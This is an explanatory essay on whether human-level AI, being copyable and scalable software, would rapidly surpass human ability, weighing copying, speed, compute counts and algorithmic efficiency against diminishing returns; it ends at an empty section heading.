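# Human-level AI as software: copying, optimisation, scaling and diminishing returns

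## The argument that AI would be software, and the argument from diminishing returns

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person, at a comparable cost. It would be software, with its abilities stored in a file of numbers called the model's weights, and it would run on any computer with enough memory and processing power. People can copy software, run it on faster chips, rewrite it or give it more machines, but they can't do any of this to a brain. Forecasters often conclude from this that AI would far surpass human ability soon after reaching it. Critics answer that each extra copy, speed-up or improvement would add less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. If returns diminish sharply enough, progress beyond human level could be slow or stop early.

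In steps, the argument from software runs as follows:

1. A human-level AI is a program.
2. Its owners can copy the program, run it faster, edit it and give it more hardware.
3. Each of these changes yields more intellectual work, or better work.
4. None of them needs a discovery as hard as the one that produced human-level AI, so abilities well beyond the human range follow soon after.

Bostrom (2003) made the point about copying most plainly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which says that a second copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. Few critics deny that. The dispute is about how much more work each change yields and how long "soon" is, neither of which the list specifies.

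### Where the software argument comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument depended on the machine's skill at design. Twenty years later the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added speed and copying to the argument.

The speed argument is the better known of the two. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reports it as starting from the assumptions that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, and within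 those four years speed would pass every finite level. Chalmers did not expect infinite speed, since physics sets limits, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. The argument's weak point is the time each round takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Chip factories need some minimum time to produce a new generation of chips, however fast the designers think. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth may still be very fast, but it can no longer reach infinity in finite time.

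Solomonoff's own model describes a growing population more than faster thinkers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal and training the next one very little, because the contents of memory transfer quickly from one machine to another. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

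dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant A so that a research community of constant size would double x, the computing power a dollar buys, every four years. For any positive rate of spending R, the size of the community, c, goes to infinity at a finite date. That date is less than five years away if a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and a little over 21 years away at a hundredth of that spending. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the machines' own research. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over about eleven years. Even that figure depends on the second equation holding throughout,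 so that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the pace of progress, however many there are and however much they have already found.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that even if nobody improved the software, a human-level AI would think many times faster than a person after a few doublings of processor speed, which he assumed would continue every 18 months. He called this "weak superintelligence". Skills can also be copied. Once one AI has mastered a field, later ones can load its weights and start at the same level, whereas every human expert has to train from the beginning. Bostrom's argument that AI would quickly pass human level did not depend on when it would reach that level. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below one half.

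In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the case to ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. The research group AI Impacts reprints the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical signals travel at the speed of light. These ratios compare only components. A chip that switches ten million times faster than a neuron does not make a mind think ten million times faster, because the brain does an enormous number of things at once. In software, a "copy clan" of identical programs with one goal would avoid the quarrels of human groups, and a billion copies could synchronise their memories every hour.

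*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) is the fullest catalogue of digital minds' advantages. A digital mind here is any mind that runs as software, whether engineers trained it or copied it from a human brain (an "upload"). Sotala sorted the advantages into four groups.

| Group | Advantages | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Greater serial speed; greater parallel power and memory | Continued progress in hardware |
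| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new mental modules for special tasks; motivation without boredom or fatigue | Minds that are easy to understand and modify |
| Co-operation | Copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Enough hardware for the copies; modifiable minds for the rest |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from biases due to limited computation or false assumptions, from the habit of treating all minds as human, and from socially convenient beliefs | Modifiable minds, or an AI that never had the biases |

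A mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. On a benchmark problem in production planning, performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, and Sotala cites a breakdown in which hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Adding processors may help less, because some of a job may not run in parallel. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If nine-tenths of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it run just under ten times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

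Sotala left open how far anyone could realise these advantages. A commentary on the list, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), found it a reasonably powerful case for machine superiority, but not enough for an intelligence explosion. That would require showing that the advantages let each machine build a better one.

Chalmers had tried to fill part of this gap with the idea of an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, and Chalmers doubted that brain emulation is, since a more exact emulation of a brain would still only match that brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. If one of them produces human-level AI, developers can improve that method to get more intelligent AI "soon after", which Chalmers took to mean within decades,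 a more modest claim than that of the speed argument.

### From advantages to feasibility

A decade later, AI Impacts (2022) gave a more cautious derivation. It defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some.

The derivation starts with human brains, which together show that matter can do every task people do, at the cost of a person's labour. Nothing suggests that brains are close to the limit of what is possible, except on tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy and head size, and machines have the advantages Bostrom lists. Superhuman AI is therefore very likely physically possible.

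Some things are possible but cannot be made on purpose. For example, nobody may ever be able to reproduce the exact configuration of the water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago. AI Impacts finds no comparable obstacle for minds, and notes that existing AI systems already do many human-like tasks at some level, so human-level AI is very likely feasible too. Since such systems could do most human work better or more cheaply, their economic value would be at least on the scale of the world labour market, and someone would probably build them.

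The conclusion is that superhuman AI will very likely exist "at some point". The derivation doesn't specify when, how fast or at what cost, so it would remain sound even if the step from human level to superhuman took fifty years and cost more than all earlier steps combined. The definition also requires superiority on only some tasks, so a system that was human-level in general and far better at mathematics would meet it. Feasibility in this sense therefore gives little support to the word "soon" in the argument from software.

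### The argument from diminishing returns

A critic can accept everything in that derivation. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. AI systems had typically improved quickly at first and then run into great difficulties. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, a system can keep improving itself forever without ever more than doubling its original intelligence.

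Chalmers had already considered this objection, and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Suppose a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, intelligence would be only about 21% above its starting point. An intelligence explosion therefore needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers found the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability can have huge effects. Alan Turing designed a computer, something the average person never does, although his brain differed little from an average one. But one example cannot establish a general rate, and Turing also had the advantage of working at a time when the idea was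 within reach.

The halving series is no better as evidence, because it is only an illustration and its ceiling comes from the choice to halve each gain. Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also diminish, yet their sum has no upper limit. The sum grows extremely slowly, taking more than 33,000 rounds to reach 10. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not imply a ceiling, though progress without one can still be very slow.

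Critics have offered two reasons why returns should diminish. The first is that problems may get harder faster than minds get better. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each advance. They called this the "complexity brake", and Walsh takes up their argument. The second reason is that researchers can discover each idea only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI research, which has already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Each further improvement takes more research effort than the last.

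Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list diminishing returns first among four frictions. They note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Additional researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues still think AI could overcome these frictions, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, places the burden of proof on those who predict a singularity, and finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough support for his growth assumptions.

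The rapid growth of AI companies' spending on compute and data suggests that further gains cost more than earlier ones. It does not show how steeply returns diminish, or whether a much larger supply of research labour would make up for it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) nevertheless treats this growth as a refutation of the intelligence explosion. The same paper classed self-improvement as unobserved, but that judgement is now out of date. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

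Those who expect rapid progress usually reply that AI would add a very large supply of research effort. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once AI labour is about as large as human labour, total effort would surge. Whether progress would surge too depends on how much progress the additional effort produces.

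### Forms that returns can take

The simplest way to express that response is a power law, in which output is proportional to input raised to some exponent *a*. Returns are constant if *a* is 1 and diminishing if it is between 0 and 1. Doubling output requires multiplying input by 2^(1/*a*).

| Returns | Input needed to double output | Output from a million times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 times |
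| Exponent 0.5 | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| Exponent 0.2 | 32 times | about 16 times |
| Exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times | about 4 times |
| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting point | The original output plus six equal additions |
| Saturation | Eventually no amount is enough | No more than the ceiling |

Returns diminish, as the critics say, whether the exponent is 0.5 or 0.1. At 0.5, a million copies would still transform research, as the forecasters say, but at 0.1 they would do the work of only about four. Showing that returns diminish therefore doesn't establish which case applies.

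Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold rise in input adds the same fixed amount of output, so going from 10 machines to 100 adds as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Under a power law, each tenfold rise multiplies output by the same factor, so output eventually grows far more than under logarithmic returns. Saturation is the most restrictive case, because gains shrink to nothing as output approaches a ceiling, as in tic-tac-toe or in a job that Amdahl's law limits to a tenfold speed-up. Ord adds that the ceiling may lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point, so output could still grow enormously before reaching it.

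Returns can also be more than proportional. Solomonoff wrote in an afterthought to the 1985 essay that multiplying one machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, which would mean an exponent above 1. His reason was that the machine's parts would share ideas far more fully than two scientists can by talking.

A thought experiment from Chan and colleagues bears on the lower rows of the table. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. At an exponent of 0.2, a tenfold cut would reduce output by only 37%, and at 0.5 by 68%. If their intuition is right, it counts against the very low exponents. But the same exponent might not apply to a tenfold increase from today's level, because the exponent may fall as effort grows.

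Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the units. Walsh and Chalmers both note that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Similarly, a power law becomes logarithmic returns if output is recorded as its logarithm. A test score may rise by equal steps while the number of jobs the system can do multiplies, so a measured curve is informative only about the output measured.

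### Three kinds of output

Intellectual output can grow in three ways. Someone may finish the same work sooner, do more work at once, or do work that was impossible before. Bostrom's 2014 book calls the corresponding forms of superintelligence speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares them to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better ones.

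Extra speed and extra people bring different returns even on a single task. The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would, though they could look up ten different facts in the time one person needs for one.

Work that was impossible before is the hardest to infer from the other two. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the example of an air conditioner. A person in 1517 who saw the full design could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Walsh makes the opposite point that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. His example shows that speed does not always create new abilities, but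 it is less relevant to a human-level AI, which could already do physics and might discover the gas laws for itself if it could do a thousand years of thinking in one year.

Forecasters on both sides confuse one kind of increase in research with another. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community a hundred times larger, then asked readers to picture a century of inventions, from relativity and quantum mechanics to the laser, arriving in one year. A larger community could do more work at once, but it would not necessarily make a century's progress in a year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The laser rests on quantum mechanics, so its inventors could not have started before the theory existed. Critics make a similar mistake when they cite the slowing pace of discovery per researcher as evidence that greater intelligence would achieve little, because those figures come from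 adding more people of ordinary human ability.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since minds that were fast or numerous enough could design a better one. How many minds and years this would take depends on the returns to design work, which the advantages of software do not determine.

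## Copying a trained model and running it faster

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running the copy costs a good deal. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes, about as much as a laptop's disk holds, and a data centre can send the file to another machine in minutes. Running the copy takes chips with enough fast memory to hold the weights, and electricity for as long as it runs.

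One loaded set of weights can serve many instances. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, works this out for K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The instances share the weights and the rack's time, but each keeps its own working memory of the text it has read and written. This memory takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of a word). Adding instances raises the rack's total output until about 870 of them share it. After that, the arithmetic units are fully busy, and each new instance only slows the others down. If the instances read 25,000 tokens each, the limit falls to 130.

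### How many instances the training hardware can run

A developer that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run a great many instances of it. To produce one token, each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights in use needs about 2N operations. Learning from a token takes about 6N, because the training program must also work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same amount of computation could produce

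6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but its training cost more in the same proportion.

Suppose D is 30 trillion, and a "worker" is one instance producing 50 tokens a second without pause. The training compute could then produce 90 trillion tokens. A worker produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so this is about 57,000 worker-years. If training took three months, the same cluster could do that much work in another three months by running about 228,000 workers at once. Twice as many chips could run twice as many workers, so adding hardware gives constant returns in the number of instances.

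The sum leaves out several things, one of which, the computation used in later stages of training, makes it too low. Developers now follow the first stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that these later stages have begun to use as much computation as the first, or more. A developer that used an equal amount of computation on them within the same three months would need a cluster twice as large, which could run twice as many workers.

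The other omissions make it too high. Epoch AI assumes that agents doing coding work typically read 25 tokens for each one they write, and reading takes computation too. Fetching data from memory is a tighter limit. In training, the chips process all the tokens of a text together, but an instance writing text has to finish each token before it starts the next. For every token, the rack must fetch the weights and each instance's working memory again, which leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

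Far fewer instances can run at once when each has to process a long text. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in use at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second from K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per instance, the minimum speed in the estimate, that is about 570 million instances in the first case and 14 million in the second. Work that requires keeping a long project in mind is closer to the second case.

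### Why published counts differ

The largest well-known count of copies is in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) gave a forecast for the end of the decade. Eth and Davidson counted copies of a current model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Later that year, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many people's work OpenAI's actual hardware could do, on tasks within the models' ability.

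| Estimate | Hardware | Count | What one worker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Cluster that trained the model in three months | 228,000 at once | 50 tokens a second |
| Cold Takes | Compute that trained a human-level AI around 2036 | Several hundred million for a year | 10^14 operations a second |
| *What will GPT-2030 look like?* | Compute of the organisation that trained the model | 1.8 million years of work (0.4 to 10 million) | Human working speed |
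| Forethought | Compute that trained a leading model of 2025 | Probably hundreds of thousands, and many millions within a few years | About ten words a second |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | A person's output in a working day |

Karnofsky assumed 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 a second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. At 50 tokens a second, 10^14 operations a second implies a model with a trillion weights in use, and using 10^30 operations to train that model would take about 170,000 trillion tokens. This is more than 5,000 times the 30 trillion in the worked example, and the number of copies is larger by the same factor. Karnofsky offered the figure as a simplified illustration, and he assumed ten times as much training compute as anyone would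 have in 2036, according to the central estimate in the forecast he relied on. The figure is a poor guide to how many copies of a present-day model its developer could run.

Eth and Davidson's count is close to the worked example's. At ten words (about 13 tokens) a second, the example's cluster could run about 860,000 instances. Eth and Davidson also warn that the first AI able to automate research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million instances would do the work of only a few thousand experts. This warning applies to every row of the table.

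The largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's count is also how much work a token represents. Epoch estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would equal the work of 80 million people. But OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method divides the company's computing power by a guess at the brain's, and gives about 100,000. The highest of these estimates is 800 times the lowest, although all of them are for the same hardware.

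GPT-5's token use also lets us estimate how many employees the instances in the worked example would match. At 50 tokens a second, an instance would take between half an hour and five and a half hours to do an hour of human work. Since instances work through nights and weekends, 228,000 of them would match between 170,000 and 1.7 million full-time staff on tasks the models can do. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. If that number is high, electricity could seriously limit how many instances anyone can run.

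Genewein and colleagues estimate that what they call effective compute grows tenfold a year. This is the rounded-down product of three yearly increases: about 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending on hardware, and threefold in the efficiency of algorithms. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years, enough to run more instances than there are people for every one running today. Computing power per dollar and hardware spending together account for 3.75-fold growth a year, close to the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in the world's capacity to run a fixed model. The rest depends on algorithms continuing to improve.

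The factor of ten billion also depends on the model staying the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that more capable models may each need much more compute, and that developers may use a large part of the new hardware for research or generating training data.

### Faster thinking

Hardware can also make each instance think faster. The leading models that Epoch AI checked in spring 2026 ran at between 30 and 60 tokens a second, or about four to seven times the pace at which people think in words. That is far less than Bostrom's ten-million-to-one ratio between processor and neuron speeds would suggest, because producing each token takes many processor cycles. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, during which a processor goes through 40 million cycles and a neuron could fire four times. The chips use these cycles to fetch weights, pass results to one another and do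 billions of operations.

A developer can buy more speed by spreading one model over more chips, but only up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows why. With n chips, each has to read only 1/n of the weights for every token. But the chips must also combine their results several times in each layer of the model, and the delay grows roughly with the square root of n. In the simplest version of the model,

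time per token = M/n + c(√n − 1),

where M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights and c measures the delay between chips. For Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, on Nvidia's H100 chips, M is about 42 milliseconds and c about 0.64. The formula then gives these speeds:

| Chips | Tokens a second for each instance | Cost per token, relative to two chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 1 |
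| 8 | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 236 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 162 | 15 |

Going from two chips to eight is good value for money. Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. The fastest commercial service using Nvidia chips ran this model at about 150 tokens a second, so the formula is roughly right even though it leaves out many details.

Running instances faster means running fewer of them on the same chips. Each group of chips serves the same number of instances in every row of the table, so a developer that moves from groups of two to groups of 26 has a thirteenth as many instances, each five times as fast, and total output falls by more than half. Speed therefore has diminishing returns, unlike the number of instances, and past some point the returns are negative.

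This makes some forecasts of speed look too high. Steinhardt expected a 2030 model to work five times as fast as people, or 125 times as fast for five times the price per operation. The forecast fits Steinhardt's earlier rule that doubling the price quadruples the speed. Erdil finds that the rule eventually fails because of delays between chips. At 125 times human speed, an instance would produce about 1,000 tokens a second, over four times the maximum in the table.

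Groq's chips can raise the maximum speed by keeping the weights in faster memory, so Erdil leaves them out of the comparison. Providers also raise it by using a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples the number of tokens generated per second.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. If he means writing speed, a million such instances would need 7 to 70 times the output of the cluster in the worked example. Clusters are growing fast enough to make the lower end plausible within a year or two.

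Speed is often worth the loss of output, because a single fast instance doesn't have to coordinate with others. An instance that runs ten times faster can do ten days' thinking in one day while keeping the whole problem in its working memory. Ten slower instances would have to divide the problem, which isn't always possible, then wait for one another and combine their results.

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose a biologist's project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of growing cells. Thinking ten times faster cuts it from 20 days to 11, and thinking a hundred times faster cuts it only to about 10. Amdahl's law applies here too, with cell growth as the part that can't be sped up. Genewein and colleagues expect digital researchers to face similar delays, though smaller ones when the experiment is itself a computation. Amodei also says that the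 response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow the instances down. With enough laboratories, more copies could run more experiments in parallel, but each would take as long as before.

### Knowledge that cannot be copied or merged

All these counts assume that a model's knowledge can be copied from the machine where the model was trained to other machines. Digital chips of one type all follow the same set of basic instructions, so a program that works on one works on the rest. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) calls a computation "immortal" if people can specify it in terms of such a set and run it on any hardware that implements the set, and "mortal" otherwise.

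The term comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) considers analog hardware that learns by exploiting the electrical quirks of one device. The values it learns are useless on any other device, and when the hardware dies, the knowledge is lost. A new device can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the old one's outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

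*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level AI may need computation of this kind. If it does, the argument from software fails at its second step, because owners could not copy the program. The evidence so far suggests that human-level AI does not need it. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from digital models, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

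Mortal hardware might still be cheaper, because analog computation could in principle use less energy. Each device would then be cheap to run but expensive to train, reversing the economics of copying. A developer could train a digital model first and have every analog device learn from it, but would have to pay to train each device.

Digital copies have a milder version of the same problem once they start to learn separately. Hinton describes thousands of identical agents that study different data and pool what they learn by averaging. Developers already train large models similarly. Many groups of chips hold the same weights, each calculates changes to the weights from its own share of the data, and all apply the average before continuing. The method works because the copies never drift far apart.

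Averaging the weights of copies that have learned separately for months can fail. For example, suppose a model has only two weights and gives the right answer whenever their product is 1. If one copy learns the weights 2 and ½ and another learns ½ and 2, both are correct, but their average is 1¼ and 1¼, whose product is about 1.56. A large model can store the same skill in a vast number of ways, so two copies may well differ like this. Learning a new task can also overwrite what a model learned for an old one. Developers do sometimes merge separately trained versions of one model successfully, mostly when the changes are small, but they cannot count on this working for a million copies that have each spent a year in a different job.

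A safer method is to collect records of what the copies did, train one model on those records and send the new weights to every copy. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as writing it, so training on everything the copies wrote would take more computation than the work itself, and a developer would have to select which records to use. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's decisions can lack information a learner needs to make such decisions well. Copies can also leave one another notes, though reading them takes time. An owner who only wants more of one experienced worker can avoid both training and notes by duplicating the instance along with its working memory.

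### The price of the next copy

Once training is over, customers will pay to use the training cluster and the developer will want it for the next model. The worked example ignored both demands. Epoch AI compares the growth in capacity, which is 3.4-fold a year, with the growth in the number of tokens that Google and other providers process, which has been about tenfold a year. It concludes that the price of using the largest models is likely to rise, and notes that Anthropic has already cut its customers' allowances at busy hours. Token counts mix small models with large ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell at least fivefold a year. This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, because last year's abilities can get cheaper while access to the newest models gets more expensive.

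Human-level AI would make the chip shortage worse, because nearly every employer would have a use for it. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* imagines people who run as software and must earn money for server time, and who must buy a long server contract before they can copy themselves. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. Competition would keep the price near the lower figure if there were plenty of chips. In a shortage, employers would bid against one another until hiring a copy cost nearly as much as hiring the engineer, and the price would stay that high until chip makers caught up with demand.

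## Making the software more efficient

Developers who can't get more chips can try to reduce the computation needed to train or run the model. More efficient training lets them build a better model on the same hardware, and reducing the computation needed to run it lets them run more instances. If a new version of the model in the worked example needed a third as much computation per token, the same cluster could run about 680,000 instances instead of 228,000.

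### What engineers can change

A model's architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns its input into output. In 2017 and 2018, researchers began to replace the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which can process all the words of a training text at once. Most current language models are Transformers. A later design, the mixture of experts, splits a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies for its estimate that this design roughly halves the computation needed.

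Better data can also reduce the compute that training needs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer datasets start from scrapes of the whole web, and a small model picks out the text most likely to improve a larger one. Developers also pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more.

In distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's early language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce abilities that a larger model already has, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the original.

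Engineers can also store numbers less precisely. Ordinary programs often use 32 bits for each number, whereas K2.6 uses four bits for each weight, which allows only 16 values. Using fewer bits reduces the amount of data fetched from memory for each token. But each weight needs at least one bit, so rounding could shrink a four-bit model by at most another factor of four.

Programmers can make code faster by having it do the same calculations in an order that suits the chip better. Justine Tunney's *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs* (2024) describes 84 new routines that made ordinary processors read prompts 30% to 500% faster. This kind of gain is limited too, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that such tuning could speed up a careless first version 20-fold, but could speed up a version that engineers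 had already worked on for months only about threefold.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute that different methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs C operations and a new one needs C/f, the efficiency gain is a factor of f. When the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, it halves every 12/log₂(g) months. If it falls threefold each year, for example, it halves about every seven and a half months.

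Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of efficiency gains in image recognition. They found that matching AlexNet, a leading network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the compute needed had halved about every 15 months. They cautioned that this figure may greatly understate progress because it leaves out abilities that older methods could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute.

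Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) studied hundreds of language models and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over the decade to 2023, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold.

Researchers have since tried other kinds of evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale, since any single test soon becomes too easy. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public designs and datasets from different years.

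| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published language models | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 5 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold (2 to 40) | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | Judgement, covering all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 4 months |
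| Patel and Han | Experiments with small models | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) | 18 months |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, which leaves few models to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold gain monthly for a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI discards such implausible results, but the more plausible ones also rest on a handful of models. Developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and an analysis that credits one for the effect of the other could overstate the yearly gain by as much as ninefold.

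Patel and Han avoided these problems by training the models themselves, but they tested only small ones. They also left out reinforcement learning and data written by other models, so their figure is probably too low for a leading developer. A comparison of two models trained with the same amount of compute supports a higher rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, and Epoch AI translates this difference into a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several-fold a year".

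### The price of a fixed ability

Cheaper training doesn't always make a model cheaper to run, so running costs need a separate estimate. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models with public weights, which sell at close to cost because any company can offer them. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. After the researchers adjusted for hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better software.

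Prices fell fastest for the strongest models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of matching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of matching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall. As the best models improve, developers train small models on their outputs, and the small models reach scores that once required a large model.

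Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and wrote far more text before answering. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. The first human-level AI might therefore be expensive to run, even if an equally capable model cost a small fraction of that two years later.

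### Why the first human-level system could improve a great deal

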